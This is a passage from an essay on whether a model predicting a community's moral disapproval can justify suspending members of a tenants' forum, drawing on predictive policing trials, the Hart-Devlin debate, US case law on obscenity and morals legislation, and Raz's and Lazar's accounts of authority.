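The most favorable trial of place-based prediction ran in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions between 2011 and 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues) compared PredPol's algorithm with human crime analysts. Each day, both produced a map of small boxes for officers to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know two methods were in use. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, the trial covered 510 days. Compared with the analysts' maps, the algorithm's maps reduced burglary and vehicle crime by an average of 7.4% per thousand minutes of patrol. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* gives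 the effect as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels.

The design was strong, although the R Street Institute notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. Victims often report burglaries and stolen cars, so records of these crimes depend less on patrols than records of drug crime do. The trial therefore tested the software where feedback is probably weak. It also switched between the two methods' maps from day to day in the same divisions, so a gradual distortion of the records would have affected both methods, and the comparison could have missed it.

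The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) describes a trial of a different model, which police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built themselves. Three of six districts were randomly assigned to use forecasts of property crime, while the other three used ordinary maps of recent crime clusters. All six got extra money for overtime. Researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups over the seven-month study. Property crime in two of the forecasting districts fell by an average of 35% in the first four months, but rose again as officers put in less effort.

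Six districts are too few to rule out a useful effect. The early drop may have come from hard work, better information or both. The researchers suggest that the forecasts may have added little to what the ordinary maps already showed. This wouldn't contradict the Los Angeles result, since a model can outperform one department's analysts without outperforming another's maps.

Chicago's police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of people they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, which used a list of 426 people. Those on the list were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers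 may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases.

The comparison group wasn't chosen at random, so the people on the list may have differed from it in ways the researchers couldn't measure. According to Fortune (2016), the original idea was for social workers to reach people before they became involved in violence, and Hollywood blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the program than on prediction itself. The result is still troubling for Stability because the police based the list partly on arrest data. If being on the list leads to more arrests, those arrests can make a person look more dangerous the next time someone calculates a score.

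The wider evidence is also mixed. The R Street Institute reports that a 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strictest standard. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that almost none matched a reported crime. A low hit rate is expected when each prediction covers a small area for a short time, so a more useful test is whether a simple map would have done better. The Institute finds stronger evidence for focused deterrence, in which police directly warn the people at highest risk and offer them social services. A forecast may therefore do more good when it leads to help as well as a warning.

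### Objections to decisions based on predictions

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that much automated decision-making about people is illegitimate by default. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about her on that basis. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They identify seven flaws:

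| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | Similar problem on the tenants' forum |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Higher bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely | A suspended member may come back angrier |
| The model predicts a substitute for what matters | A health program predicted patients' costs instead of their needs | Ratings of offensiveness stand in for rule-breaking |
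| The training data don't match the setting | Violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in some places as in a bail tool's data | The raters may live in another country |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A tool for predicting sepsis did much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed | The model may have to guess what a joke meant |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS, a tool used in bail decisions, has unequal false positive rates | The model may misread a minority's dialect |
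| Contestability costs time and money | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no recourse | Staff must read appeals |
| People change their behavior to suit the score | A proposed kidney allocation score would have given some patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | Members learn to insult one another in code |

Wang and colleagues respond to an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems require only a good prediction. Kleinberg's team gave the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She needs to know only whether it will rain, because her umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this. Suspending people may change both their behavior and other members' opinions, so it doesn't fit the umbrella example.

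Wang and colleagues' critique doesn't apply directly to moral prediction models. They exclude PredPol because it makes decisions about places, and they exclude models that imitate past human judgments because these don't predict a future event. A moderation model usually classifies a comment that already exists, so the difficulty of predicting someone's life matters much less. Most of the other flaws still apply, as the last column shows. They add that a model trained on past judgments inherits all the limitations of human judgment except inconsistency.

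They conclude that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful before anyone uses them. This is reasonable when a mistake could deprive someone of her liberty or her home. But a fair test would also examine what the system replaces, because rejecting an algorithm for its biased data does little good if an officer then relies on the same data from memory. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that police analysts have often used the same skewed records, with similarly unequal results.

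### Why statistical rules often beat human judgment

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews evidence that simple formulas tend to predict better than people do. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl concluded that when a problem has a few possible outcomes, and a human expert and a statistical rule have the same information, the rule will predict at least as well as the expert.

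One of his examples came from parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and work history, giving 1 for a favorable answer and 0 otherwise, and added up the points. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended. Of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists:

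| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the points gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found the same pattern. In one review of 136 predictions, mechanical rules beat experts by at least about five percentage points in 46% of cases, roughly matched them in 48%, and did clearly worse in less than 6%. Another review, of 48 predictions, favored statistical methods in 52% of cases and experts in 10%.

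Recht argues that the way researchers score predictions largely explains this. If they judge predictions by average accuracy, and the future resembles the past, the best method is a statistical rule that predicts whatever usually happened in similar cases. An expert may notice something unusual that the rule ignores. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. On average, such cases are too rare to make up for the expert's other mistakes.

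Meehl's argument gives an operator a good reason to test a model before assuming that human moderators do better. A moderator who makes yes-or-no decisions on hundreds of comments a day is in much the position he described. Handing every doubtful case to a moderator could make decisions worse unless she has information the model lacks, such as that the man drilling at midnight was stopping a flood.

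The evidence mainly supports the Accuracy premise, however. A rule can predict the official record better than any expert and still reproduce its flaws. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, warn that a model that accurately predicts re-arrest may be quite inaccurate about actual crime. According to Laufer, Burgess's work also linked parole violations to race and national origin, and officials in Nebraska used his findings to refuse parole to Black people and immigrants. The rule's advantage over experts also depends on the future resembling the past, so enforcement that changes people's behavior can reduce it.

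Statistical rules may nevertheless make a system more lenient. In 2017, New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion over pretrial detention with an algorithmic risk assessment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Liu, Raji and colleagues caution in the paper that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that accompany them, but the example shows that using risk scores needn't lead to more people in jail.

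### Predictive policing in 2026

Some of the best-known American programs have closed. Chicago ended its list in 2019, after the city's inspector general criticized it for unreliable scores and for attaching consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, some of them children, and sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night. In a 2024 lawsuit settlement, the office paid four residents $105,000, admitted that it had violated people's constitutional rights, and agreed to end the program permanently.

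Police have continued to use predictive tools after these closures. In its July 2026 review, the R Street Institute describes a shift from stand-alone products to larger packages of police technology. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over the clients of PredPol's successor, Geolitica, and now includes forecasts in a wider set of products. This bundling makes it harder for outsiders to tell which decisions depend on a forecast. The Institute recommends that police adopt such tools cautiously, and only with independent tests and regular audits for bias.

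Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, although these can lead to heavier policing of everyone who lives there.

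A model that predicts whether tenants will find a comment offensive falls outside this ban too, because it doesn't predict crime. The ban could apply if the police fed a tenant's comments into such a model, treated the scores as a measure of her character, and used them alone to estimate how likely she was to commit an offence.

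## When a community's moral opinion justifies coercion

Suppose a forum's model predicts disapproval accurately, the members are right to disapprove, and enforcement doesn't distort their later ratings. To justify suspending people, the operator still needs the Coercion premise, that it is permissible to prevent or punish acts of this kind.

John Stuart Mill proposed the best-known limit on coercion in *On Liberty* (1859). According to his harm principle, a society may coerce one of its members only to prevent harm to others. The member's own good, whether physical or moral, isn't a sufficient reason. Mill applied the principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties, so it is relevant to a forum as well as a criminal court. Even when an act harms others, people still have to ask whether interfering would do more good than leaving the act alone.

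Mill's harm principle would rule out very little coercion if being upset by other people's behavior counted as harm. Mill denied that the offense others take at a person's opinion carries the same weight as that person's attachment to it, just as a thief's wish to steal a purse doesn't carry the same weight as the owner's wish to keep it. An offensiveness score doesn't separate injury from disapproval, because a woman insulted by a comment and a reader who merely dislikes the commenter's religion can give it the same rating.

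### Devlin's argument for enforcing morality

In 1957, a British government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. It argued that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, took no position on the recommendation but rejected the principle behind it. His argument runs as follows:

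1. Shared ideas about right and wrong are part of what makes a group of people a society, and a society that loses them will disintegrate.
2. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs to exist, as it does when it punishes treason.
3. It may therefore use the law to protect its shared morality, and no kind of immorality is exempt in principle, however private.
4. For the law's purposes, an act is immoral if every "right-minded" person would consider it so.
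5. The law should punish only those immoral acts that ordinary people find intolerable.

Devlin illustrated the first step with monogamy. He wrote that England adopted the practice because it was Christian, but that it bound non-Christians too because family life had come to depend on it. He supported the third step with the law on consent, under which a killer can't defend himself by proving that his victim asked to die. This suggested to Devlin that the law protects a moral principle, the sanctity of life, as well as individuals. He added that a man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but a society would suffer if half its population did so.

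The last two steps set a much higher standard than majority disapproval. Devlin wrote that nine people in ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still say it is none of their business. His test was whether any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree unanimously after discussion. If 90% of people condemn an act, the chance that twelve random people all condemn it before any discussion is 0.9^12, or about 28%. About 94% of people would have to condemn it for that chance to reach 50%. Discussion might then bring the twelve together or divide them further.

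Devlin argues that even unanimous dislike of a practice isn't enough to justify coercion. There must be "a real feeling of reprobation" and a deliberate judgment that the practice injures society. He thinks lawmakers should respect privacy as far as possible. They should also be slow to act on new moral questions, because indignation may fade within a generation, and repealing the law may then look like approval of the act. His argument doesn't support a company that suspends people for comments that 60% of members dislike.

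### Hart's and Dworkin's objections

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1959 article and in his book *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), relying on the distinction between positive and critical morality. Whether a society should enforce the moral opinions it actually holds is a question of critical morality, so pointing out that the society condemns an act can't settle it.

Hart also asked for evidence that departures from conventional sexual morality destroy societies. Devlin had written that history shows moral loosening is often the first stage of disintegration, but gave no cases. Hart compared the claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He accepted that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty, but that doesn't mean it needs every part of its current code. Devlin could make his claim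 true by defining a society with a different morality as a different society. "Disintegration" would then mean only that people had changed their moral views, and it is hard to see why the law should prevent that.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected in a 1966 essay to Devlin's account of what a community's morality is. Dworkin agreed that a community's morality can count in lawmaking. But he argued that someone has a moral position only if she has reasons for it and applies them consistently, and that some reasons don't qualify:

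- prejudice, such as the belief that members of a group deserve less respect because of a trait that has nothing to do with merit
- a personal emotional reaction, such as disgust
- a factual belief too implausible for her to accept by her ordinary standards of evidence
- parroting, or repeating that "everyone knows" the act is wrong.

A lawmaker who is told of a moral consensus against an act should therefore check why people condemn it. If most of them are disgusted by it or repeating one another, there may be no moral consensus to enforce, however many of them there are.

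### Devlin's best answers

Devlin responded to Hart's demand for evidence when he republished the lecture in 1965. He explained that departures from shared morality, like subversive acts, can threaten society even though not all of them do, so neither can be wholly beyond the law's reach. This claim is more modest and more plausible. But everyone knows how a rebellion can bring down a government, whereas Devlin never explained in similar detail how private sexual conduct could bring down a society.

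Devlin also argued that the law already punishes immorality through sentencing, since judges give harsher sentences for more wicked crimes. Hart replied that the reasons for prohibiting an act are separate from the reasons for choosing its penalty. Feinberg argues in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* that this reply simply denies the opposing assumption without explanation. Devlin thought the only question was what justifies the sentence. Yet a forum committee could prohibit threats because they frighten people, and give a longer suspension to someone who made one out of malice. It wouldn't follow that the committee may suspend people for malice that breaks no rule.

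One reply to Dworkin's objection is that few people can defend even their soundest moral beliefs. Devlin observed that deliberate cruelty to animals disgusts almost everyone, and said that "rational argument" doesn't determine such matters. A person who condemns cruelty but can't explain why may still be right. But Dworkin's test requires only reasons, not a theory, and "it hurts the animal" would surely pass.

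The hardest of Devlin's answers to dismiss is that if ordinary people's moral opinions don't determine what the law enforces, someone else's will. He distrusted an educated elite that claimed to reason better than everyone else. Hart answered that a majority may be entitled to govern and still be open to criticism for how it uses its power. That is correct, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the critics and the majority disagree.

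Devlin's standard was also less repressive in practice than his critics feared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* reports that he didn't think moral feeling around 1960 was widespread or intense enough to put consensual homosexual sex beyond toleration. But his test would have allowed the law to punish it if people had felt more strongly, even though stronger disgust wouldn't have made the conduct more harmful. *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)* (Lacey, 2023) describes a recent revival of legal moralism, the view that immorality can itself be a reason for criminal punishment.

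### What a model could tell apart

A model trained on ratings of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can't tell which of these tests an act meets. An operator could get some of the missing information by asking people other questions:

| What the argument requires | How an operator could look for it |
|---|---|
| Mill: the act harms someone else | Ask the people it affected and look at what happened to them |
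| Devlin: members think the act is the community's business | Ask whether anyone should stop it, separately from whether it is bad |
| Devlin: the feeling against it is intense | Have raters use a scale |
| Devlin: people agree after discussion | Convene a panel |
| Hart: the community suffers if it tolerates the act | Track whether members leave or stop posting |
| Dworkin: the objection isn't prejudice, disgust or parroting | Ask for reasons and test whether people apply them consistently |

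A model could learn to predict the answers to several of these questions, including how strongly members feel and whether they want anyone to intervene. It would have more trouble applying Dworkin's test. An operator could show different members two versions of a comment about a broken lift, one in which a woman mentions her husband and one in which a man mentions his. If 3% object to the first and 40% to the second, members clearly aren't objecting to people discussing their families on a repairs page. But the result doesn't show whether the objectors are prejudiced or hold a sincere religious view of marriage, or whether either would justify silencing the man. Members may also learn to give more respectable reasons once they know that the company discounts certain reasons.

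Whether the community should enforce its opinion is, as Hart argued, a moral question, so no prediction of the members' answers can settle it.

### Community standards in obscenity trials

American courts do use community opinion to decide whether some material is criminally obscene. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), began when a restaurant manager in Newport Beach and his mother opened an envelope containing five sexually explicit advertising brochures that they hadn't requested. The Court ruled that a jury may find a work obscene only if all three of these conditions hold:

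- The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court treated prurience and offensiveness as essentially questions of fact, which jurors could answer from their knowledge of their own community. It saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people tolerate in Las Vegas. It accepted that different juries might reach different verdicts on the same material. In Miller's trial, a police officer who had conducted a statewide survey testified about California's standards. A moral prediction model could be used as similar evidence of what people find offensive.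 In court, though, the defence could question the officer and the jury could reject his testimony.

State law must define the conduct, which gives sellers fair notice of what could lead to prosecution. Appeals courts can also review the constitutional questions independently, so a local jury doesn't have the final say.

In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that community standards don't apply to the third condition. Two attendants at adult bookstores had sold magazines to detectives, and the trial judges had told jurors to decide the whole question of obscenity by the standards of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Court held that jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, which can be true even if only a minority of people do. Justice Scalia accepted the rule but doubted that anyone can assess literary or artistic value objectively.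 His doubt is fair, but the condition still prevents a prosecutor from winning merely by proving that most people think a book is worthless.

### Whether "reasonable" means average or ideal

Community norms also influence the law through the "reasonable person" standard. In a negligence case, a jury decides whether someone who caused an injury took as much care as a reasonable person would have. Legal scholars disagree about whether this means the care people usually take or the care they ought to take. If most drivers glance at their phones, the first interpretation could excuse a driver who hit someone while looking at a phone.

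Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people interpret the word. In one experiment, 217 people answered questions about 13 quantities that matter in law. Some estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and others said what was reasonable, with or without instructions to imagine themselves on a jury. The mean answers to two of the questions were:

| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
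|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a buyer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, both with and without the jury instructions. Two smaller experiments used 20 mostly everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day, and the same pattern held for 17 of them in one experiment and 18 in the other. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) reports that more recent studies also support this intermediate standard over intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

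These group averages don't show that each person combines the two standards. If half the participants had taken "reasonable" to mean the average delay of 17 weeks and the other half the ideal of 7, the mean would also have fallen in between, at 12. Participants also estimated for themselves what was average, and people can be wrong about what others do. Ordinary usage doesn't settle how the law should use "reasonable", though Tobia argues that it is one reason to adopt a hybrid standard.

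An operator whose rule requires "reasonable courtesy" should choose its question to raters carefully. If it asks how members ought to talk to one another, the model may learn a stricter standard than members would think reasonable, but a standard based on how they do talk may be too lenient. A jury also hears what happened and why before it decides, and in a negligence case someone has been injured.

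### Counting state laws

The US Supreme Court also uses public morality to interpret the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". It applies what it has called, since 1958, "evolving standards of decency", and has often identified those standards by counting state laws. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the justices found that 30 states didn't allow the execution of people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. Twelve of these had no death penalty, and 18 exempted juveniles. The justices then judged for themselves that the punishment was excessive for such young offenders, and banned it.

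A law is better evidence of a community's considered judgment than a survey, because elected legislators have debated it and must answer for it. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), which banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, the majority mentioned opinion polls as well as state laws. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in his dissent that the Court didn't know whether the pollsters had used sound methods. The same objection applies to a moderation company that doesn't disclose who rated its comments or what it asked the raters. The *Atkins* majority also used public standards to limit punishment, whereas a forum's operator would use them to justify it.

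In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether moral disapproval is enough to justify punishment. Police in Houston entered John Lawrence's apartment after a report of a weapons disturbance and found him having sex with another man, Tyron Garner. Texas prohibited such acts between people of the same sex. The two men spent a night in custody and were each fined $200.

The Court struck down the law and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 decision that had allowed such laws. It adopted Justice Stevens's view that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral "is not a sufficient reason" for prohibiting it. The justices acknowledged that many people's objections were "profound and deep convictions", but said the issue was whether a majority could use the criminal law to enforce them on everyone. They noted that the case didn't involve minors, coercion,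 public conduct or prostitution.

The majority also counted state laws. All 50 states prohibited sodomy before 1961, but by 2003 only 13 did, and those states rarely enforced the ban against consenting adults in private. If the number of states had decided the question, the laws would have been constitutional in 1960. But Stevens also wrote in the passage that neither history nor tradition could have saved a ban on interracial marriage, so the count was only supporting evidence.

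Justice O'Connor agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Texas punished same-sex couples for acts that it allowed other couples, and she wrote that moral disapproval of a group can't justify treating it differently. In his dissent, Justice Scalia argued that laws against bigamy, adult incest and prostitution also depend on the majority's moral beliefs, so the decision put them all in doubt. Defenders of those laws could cite exploitation or harm to families instead, but Scalia was right that they would then have to show that these harms occur. The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman interprets the decision as giving moral disapproval some weight, but too little to justify such a burden on liberty.

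These areas of law differ in who decides, what evidence they consider and what else they require:

| Question | Who decides | Evidence of community norms | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a work obscene? | A local jury, subject to appeal | Jurors' own knowledge and expert testimony | A law defines the conduct, and the work lacks serious value |
| Was someone negligent? | Usually a jury | What people do and what jurors expect of them | The carelessness caused an injury |
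| Is a punishment cruel and unusual? | Judges | State laws and how they are changing | The judges' own view of whether it is excessive |
| May a state prohibit private, consensual sex? | Judges | Legal history, current laws and enforcement | A justification beyond the majority's moral disapproval |

None of these tests allows the state to punish someone merely because a survey predicts that most people would disapprove of what she did.

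### How prevailing norms can help to justify coercion

Enforcing a convention such as driving on the left can be justified because people need a common rule. Devlin himself set aside rules such as speed limits, which the law enforces for uniformity and convenience. If most tenants in a block of flats already stop making noise at ten, that is a good reason to start the quiet hours at ten and enforce them. This reasoning does not extend to the tenants' views on marriage or God, because they can live next door to one another without agreeing about either.

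A norm can also help show that an act is harmful, as when members take a word as a slur. Public indecency is a harder case. Mill allowed society to prohibit it as an offence against good manners, though a reviewer of Devlin's book wrote in The New York Review of Books that Mill's main argument should have led him to treat it as a nuisance people must put up with. Hiding an offensive image behind a warning avoids much of the problem, because it spares those who don't want to see it without punishing the person who posted it.

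People also plan their lives around settled norms. A nurse who took a ground-floor flat because the courtyard is quiet in the mornings loses that quiet if her neighbours start holding band practice there. In *Lawrence*, the justices disagreed about reliance on *Bowers*. Scalia wrote that society had relied on it overwhelmingly, though he was referring mostly to court decisions and legislation, and the majority found no reliance that counted against overruling it. A person who merely expects her neighbours to share her morals hasn't usually arranged her life in a way that their conduct disrupts.

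A well-known norm can give fair notice too, since people can avoid what they know others will object to. But newcomers may not know the norm, and a model may apply it more strictly than anyone expects. A published rule with examples gives better notice than either the norm or the model, and adopting the rule by a fair vote further helps justify enforcing it.

Fair notice and a proper procedure make coercion fairer, but they aren't reasons to coerce anyone. Texas's law defined the prohibited acts precisely, and the state's elected legislature had passed it, but there was no harm to prevent and no need for everyone to follow the same rule. Even when there is such a reason, the penalty has to be proportionate to it.

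### Applying these conditions to the tenants' forum

A private group can enforce more of its members' tastes than the criminal law can, partly because suspension is a milder penalty than prison. An online poetry group can reasonably remove limericks just because its members dislike them, since people who want to post limericks can easily start another group. But the tenants can't easily replace a forum where the company announces repairs and all their neighbours talk, so the company has less freedom to enforce members' tastes than the poetry group does, and more reason to let suspended tenants keep reading announcements and reporting faults.

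Devlin's claim about disintegration is more plausible for a forum than for a country, because a forum can collapse if abuse drives people away. The company could also collect the evidence that Hart asked for by checking whether tenants who receive abusive replies are more likely than similar tenants to stop posting, and whether hiding such replies keeps more of them on the forum. A lasting fall in the number of users would be a harm, but more swearing among the same users would only be a change in manners.

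Suppose the model predicts that 70% of members will object to each of the following posts:

| Post | What might justify acting | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A sofa for sale, posted in the repairs section | Coordination | Move the post automatically and tell the author |
| A slur aimed at a neighbour | Harm to the neighbour | Hide it under a published rule, and pause the author's posting if it happens again |
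| Swearing about the lifts | Perhaps a courtesy rule that members adopted | Ask the author to rephrase it |
| A man's mention of his husband | Nothing in the objections themselves | Leave it up |

The same score therefore supports four different responses. Swearing is the most doubtful case. Members might reasonably agree to ban it in one section, especially if children use the forum, because people could still make their complaints without swearing. But if the ban covered the whole forum and carried a month's suspension, members' dislike of swearing would be a poor reason to cut a tenant off from her neighbours.

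A vote wouldn't justify a rule against mentioning same-sex partners, even if the rule were clear, everyone knew about it, and a large majority had approved it in a fair ballot. The rule would still stop a man from mentioning his partner, and other members can scroll past his post to find practical news, such as when the lift will be working.

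## What entitles an institution to enforce a norm

Suppose the tenants have a fair rule against threats, and a short suspension is a proportionate penalty for breaking it. A tenant guesses the administrator's password and suspends exactly the people who broke the rule. His neighbours can still object that it wasn't his job. The Authority premise is that this operator, using this system, is entitled to enforce the norm. The tenant lacks that entitlement, even though his decisions were correct.

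### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that gives a good predictor a fair chance of qualifying. On his "service conception", authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. He made three claims:

- Dependence: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
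- Normal justification: it has authority over someone if she is likely to comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by working things out herself.
- Pre-emption: its directive replaces her own weighing of those reasons, instead of being one more consideration to add.

Raz illustrated this with an arbitrator. If two tenants claim the same storage cage, they might ask a neighbour to decide. She should consider things like who was promised the cage and who needs it. They have reason to accept her decision if she is more likely than they are to judge fairly. The loser shouldn't then reopen the question, because that would defeat the purpose of asking her.

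A predictor can sometimes meet the normal justification test. For example, a woman who has just arrived from another country may not know which English words her neighbours hear as slurs, but she already has a reason not to demean them. If ten of the 200 comments she writes in a year would accidentally insult someone, and a model's warnings would prevent eight of those insults, she will probably treat her neighbours better by heeding the warnings.

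This is much less than the operator of a suspension system needs. A tenant who has lived on the estate for 40 years may be better than the model at telling what counts as rude there. If so, the model has no authority over her on Raz's test. Raz accepted that authority can vary between people and subjects, but the company wants to suspend everyone by the same standard. The newcomer also has reasons unrelated to offence, such as warning people about a dangerous boiler. If her angry post about the boiler gets a high score, following the score would make her comply less well with her reasons overall.

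Predictions of disapproval also fit badly with dependence. An arbitrator who ignored the promise and asked which tenant the onlookers liked better would be doing her job badly, even if she reported their preference accurately. Raz later added the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people can let someone else choose the quiet hours, but they have good reason to decide for themselves whether to criticise a landlord, even if they sometimes decide badly.

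The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's test may show only that someone would be wise to listen. A retired nurse may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, and he might do best to follow her instructions exactly, but she can't demand that he do so, let alone take away his food. Raz could answer that a man's diet is his own to decide. That answer doesn't cover a retired magistrate who could judge noise disputes on the estate better than anyone else but hasn't been asked to.

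### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and he asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" Democratic theorists of authority answer that people who must share a rule disagree about what it should be, so the right to decide comes from a process in which they all have an equal say.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, applies this view to computer systems. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Someone who settles, implements and enforces the norms by which an institution functions is using power to govern, and Lazar includes social media companies that police speech. He asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good decisions answer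 only the first question. The power must also be used within limits, under rules that people can know in advance, with due process and a way to hold the powerful to account. When the stakes are high, the people governed must also have authorised its holders.

Lazar rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Richard Arneson, that competence alone can give someone the right to rule. He argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. The view has some force when lives are at stake, since few people would close a water authority that prevents cholera just because its chemists were unelected. But an elected government usually appoints such a body and can dismiss its managers. The chemists' expertise is a reason to appoint them, but their powers come from the appointment.

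If tenants have authorised a committee to enforce their rules, the committee can use a model as one of its tools, within whatever limits the tenants set. The model doesn't need a separate mandate, just as a breathalyser doesn't need one when a court uses its readings. A company that lacks the authority to enforce a norm doesn't gain it by using a more accurate model.

Lazar also accepts that the demands are weaker when little is at stake, which helps the founder of an online poetry group more than it helps the company. Because the company works for the landlord and tenants can't easily replace its forum, owning the server isn't enough to entitle it to enforce norms there.

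### What the people in charge must explain

Lazar argues that power over others can be legitimate only if a reasonably competent member of the community could find out whether its holders have authority and are using it properly. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar argues that if the stranger can't show that he is a constable, the town has failed to give him authority over you.

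People who govern with computers therefore owe explanations, mainly to the community as a whole. A suspended tenant has her own reasons for wanting one, but her neighbours are owed one too, because the company is using power over all of them. People need to be able to learn which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and which humans are responsible. Lazar doesn't require an explanation of every decision in advance or an account of every parameter in a model.

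His example of how such explanations help is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically sent debt notices to people it flagged as having received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the software improperly averaged people's incomes over time. A casual worker who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the benefits she properly received while out of work would look like an overpayment. People could see this mistake without understanding a neural network, but only once the averaging rule was disclosed.

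One objection is that people should care more about accuracy than about explanations. A patient would usually choose a mysterious drug that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that this trust is often justified in medicine because researchers can test drugs in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A company could test whether its moderation model finds threats. But when tenants use the forum to organise against a rent increase, their interests conflict with the landlord's, and an assurance that the model works is a poor substitute for an explanation.

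### The case for automated consistency

Human officials often apply the same rule very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's federal immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Both judges had legal authority. An applicant randomly assigned to the stricter judge could get a hearing and reasons for the decision, and still lose because of that assignment.

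Software that gives the same answer to the same case removes this kind of luck. Fatigue and personal ties don't affect it, and auditors can test it on thousands of cases, which they couldn't do with a judge. These advantages, together with Meehl's evidence that statistical rules often predict better than experts, make a serious moral case for automation. A committee treats tenants worse if its members can suspend them on a whim than if it applies a tested model to a published rule. Democratic accounts of authority emphasise treating people as equals, and a community that shares this concern has a reason to authorise the model.

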